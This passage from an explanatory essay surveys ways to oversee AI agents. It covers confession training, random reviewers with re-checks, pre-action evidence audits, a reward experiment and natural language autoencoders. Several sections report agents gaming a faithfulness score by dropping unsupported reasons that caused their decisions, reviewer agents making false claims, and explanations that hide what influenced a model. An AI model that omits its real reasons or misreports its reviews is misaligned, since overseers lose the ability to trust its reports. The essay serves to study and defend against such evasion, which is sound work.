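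Agents that confess can also lose their protection without any change to the training method. If engineers keep the prompts that produce the fewest confessions, or retire models that confess often, they select for agents that stay silent. A company that wants honest confessions has to use them to repair its systems without favouring agents that have less to report.

### Checking the reviewers

When outsiders reward the form of a record, whoever chooses and pays the checker has a lot of influence over the result. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully once factories no longer chose or paid them and other engineers re-checked some of their readings.

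A company can copy much of this. Its software can pick the reviewer at random, so the manager can't keep asking different reviewers until one approves. The company can use a central budget to give every reviewer enough computing to open all the files. Another reviewer, built on a different model or working with a human engineer, can repeat a random fifth of the reviews without seeing the first verdict.

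Re-checking a modest share of reviews quickly exposes reviewers that often make false claims. If a reviewer makes false claims in half of its reviews and the company re-checks a fifth of all its reviews at random, each review has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. The chance of at least one exposure in ten reviews is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A reviewer that makes false claims in only one review in a hundred would probably go undetected for a long time.

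The evidence for this design comes from people, and it is less certain to work with agents. Copies of one model can share blind spots, so the second reviewer may agree with the first for the wrong reason. The analysts in the Hugging Face investigation showed a related weakness when they adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The second reviewer should therefore examine the code and the log before reading anyone's explanation.

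The other difference is that an engineer can measure the same chimney twice, but a re-checker cannot directly measure why a reviewer approved the code. It can establish whether the first reviewer opened the files and missed a fault. To find out why the reviewer approved the code, the company still has to rerun the decision with something changed. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with re-checkers could also teach them to predict the re-checker's verdict instead of examining the code.

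### Checking the evidence before the agent acts

An agent can also check its own reasoning before acting on it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method in which the agent writes four lines of reasoning in different styles and selects two that differ in structure. The agent then audits them for faults such as missing assumptions, circular arguments and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. It edits only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, up to ten times, before it acts or stores anything in memory.

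In one example, an agent was asked how many seats an arena has. In one line of reasoning, it guessed a range of 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged the guess, and the repair replaced it with the figure from a source the agent could cite. Replacing such guesses is useful in a team, where an unsupported number can look more reliable each time an agent repeats it.

The results on answers are less encouraging. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

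| Version of the method | Correct answers | Unsupported steps | Reasoning with no fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 43.7% | 9.1% | 81.4% |
| Without the repair step | 44.0% | 37.6% | 33.7% |
| Without the audit step | 43.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |

Repair removed about three-quarters of the unsupported steps, but the share of correct answers stayed the same. The answers may have depended little on the repaired steps, in which case repair mostly tidied the account of decisions the agent would have made anyway. Or repair may have corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others, which the averages would not show. The complete method outperformed ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which got 38.3 percent right, but that gain probably came from choosing among several attempts.

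The fault counts come from the same auditing procedure that guided the repairs, so they probably overstate how well the method works. Yuan and colleagues also used fairly small models, and they acknowledge that repeated audits take extra computing. Removing every visible fault from the reasoning in an audit trail makes it look more trustworthy, whether or not it drove the decision. The payments company could reduce the risk of misplaced trust by checking claims against the action log. If the reviewer's approval relies on the tests having passed, the software should reject it unless it links to the log entry that shows the result.

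### A better score from saying less

Companies will want a number that tracks whether stated reasons are getting better. The *Loyal Agents* experiment shows how such a number can mislead. Huang and colleagues gave models a decision to make, genuine evidence that they could rely on, and manipulative material such as a false claim that only a few places remained. Training used the reward

*R* = −1 + 1.5*D* + 0.5*F*

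where *D* is 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one. *F* runs from 0 to 1 and is the average degree to which genuine evidence supports each stated reason. Huang and colleagues call *F* faithfulness, but it measures whether a citation holds up and not whether the reason caused the decision.

Because *F* is an average, a model can raise it by leaving out unsupported reasons. A reply with three well-supported reasons and one unsupported reason scores 0.75. Dropping the unsupported reason raises the score to 1, although the decision and the evidence haven't changed. If the dropped reason was the actual cause of the decision, the higher-scoring reply is less informative about why the model made it.

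| Model | *F* before training | *F* after training | Right decisions before | Right decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 91% | 54% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 99% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 46% | 95% | 52% | 80% |

The scores rose much more than the share of right decisions. Over the same training, the average number of reasons per reply fell from 3.35–3.70, depending on the model, to 2.33–2.85. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase in scores comes from models withholding weaker claims. They argue that part of it is also genuine, because *F* rose from 0.76–0.81 to 0.94–0.99 when they counted only right decisions. That comparison doesn't prove this, since replies with right decisions may have become shorter too.

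Before training, Marin gave at most 3.70 reasons per reply with 46 percent support, equivalent to about 1.7 fully supported reasons. By a rough calculation, if it had only dropped its worst reasons until 2.33 remained, *F* would have reached about 74 percent. *F* reached 95 percent, so Marin must also have chosen better evidence. By the same calculation, dropping reasons could explain Llama's whole increase.

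A company that tracks a score like this should therefore also count the reasons its agents give. If the count falls while the score rises, the company can use replays to test whether the considerations agents no longer mention still change their decisions.

### Turning internal states into words

The designs so far rely on text agents write or actions software can record. If agents start to exchange internal states, or base decisions on something they never write down, an overseer might want to translate their internal states into English. A natural language autoencoder is designed to do this with two models. One reads an internal state of the monitored model and writes a short explanation in English, and the other reconstructs the state from that explanation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

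This training doesn't reward text for impressing an overseer, which removes one cause of drift. But it resembles the early experiments in which two networks were rewarded for understanding each other and drifted away from ordinary English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) proves that the usual measure of quality, the reconstruction score, can't detect such drift. Suppose the first model always writes "deadline" when it means "tests" and "tests" when it means "deadline", and the second model swaps them back. The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, so the score can stay high while a human reader gets the wrong meaning.

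Denamganaï then measured what readers do learn, using about 95 conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a monitor had to pick the true account of what happened from a set that included several fluent false ones with one or two details changed. Scores were scaled so that a baseline with shuffled evidence was 0 percent and perfect ranking was 100 percent. A language model that read the explanations scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same monitor scored between 92 and 100 percent when it read the conversation itself.

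Explanations from both Qwen and Gemma conveyed which conversation an internal state came from but lost the details that separated a true account from a false one. Private meanings were not the main reason. For Qwen, a reconstructing model that had never trained with the explaining model reconstructed internal states from its text as well as the one that had. For Gemma, the reconstructing model that had trained with the explaining model did better on some tests, which suggests some drift toward private meanings.

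Another test is closer to the problem of omitted causes. The models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, and Denamganaï reran the questions without it to find out when the hint had determined the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states, could detect this influence, but the explanations translated from those states never mentioned the hint.

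A probe trained to detect the influence of deadlines might therefore be more useful to the payments company than a translation into English. To train one, the company would need access to the model's internal states and examples in which replays had already shown that a deadline mattered. It would also have to know in advance that deadlines were worth looking for.

### What can a company do with a model it didn't train?

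| Design | Cause of drift or failure it addresses | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log with hashes | Costly recording, later tampering | Storage, cooperation from tool owners | Entries can be false from the start and contain no causes |
| Fresh agent decides from the record | Records written for another reader | An extra decision, longer records | Accepts a convincing reason that played no part |
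| Approval that can stop the action | Approvals that change nothing | Delays and mistaken objections | Careless reviews, routine overruling |
| Message swapping on a sample | Gradual drift | Replays and saved states | Misses causes that nobody thought to change |
| Confessions | Rewards for looking good | Extra training and false confessions | Reveals acts better than reasons |
| Random reviewers and re-checks | Checkers who depend on the team | Repeating some reviews | Shared blind spots |
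| Evidence checks before acting | Unsupported claims that spread | Extra computing | Can improve the text and not the decision |
| Translating internal states | Messages or causes that agents don't put into words | Access to the model's internals | Loses the details that matter |

Many companies buy access to a model but cannot train it or read its internal states, so they can use confession training and translation only if the supplier provides them. The other designs require only control over the surrounding software, except that replays also require the supplier to keep the same version of the model available.

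A company in that position should probably start with the log and the blocking rule. Both are fairly cheap, and neither requires agents to describe their motives correctly. Replays on a random sample come next because they are the only design in the table that both tests causes directly and works on models whose internals the company can't inspect. Fresh agents and re-checks are worth their cost mainly for decisions that are hard to undo.

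If the company trains agents or selects prompts to pass the replays, agents may learn to mention deadlines in every message, even when the deadline made no difference. Their reports would then omit fewer causes but give more idle reasons. To guard against this, the company can keep some tests secret from the people who tune the agents and regularly change the planted causes, so that improving the score requires agents to report whatever influenced them, not just the causes used in earlier tests.
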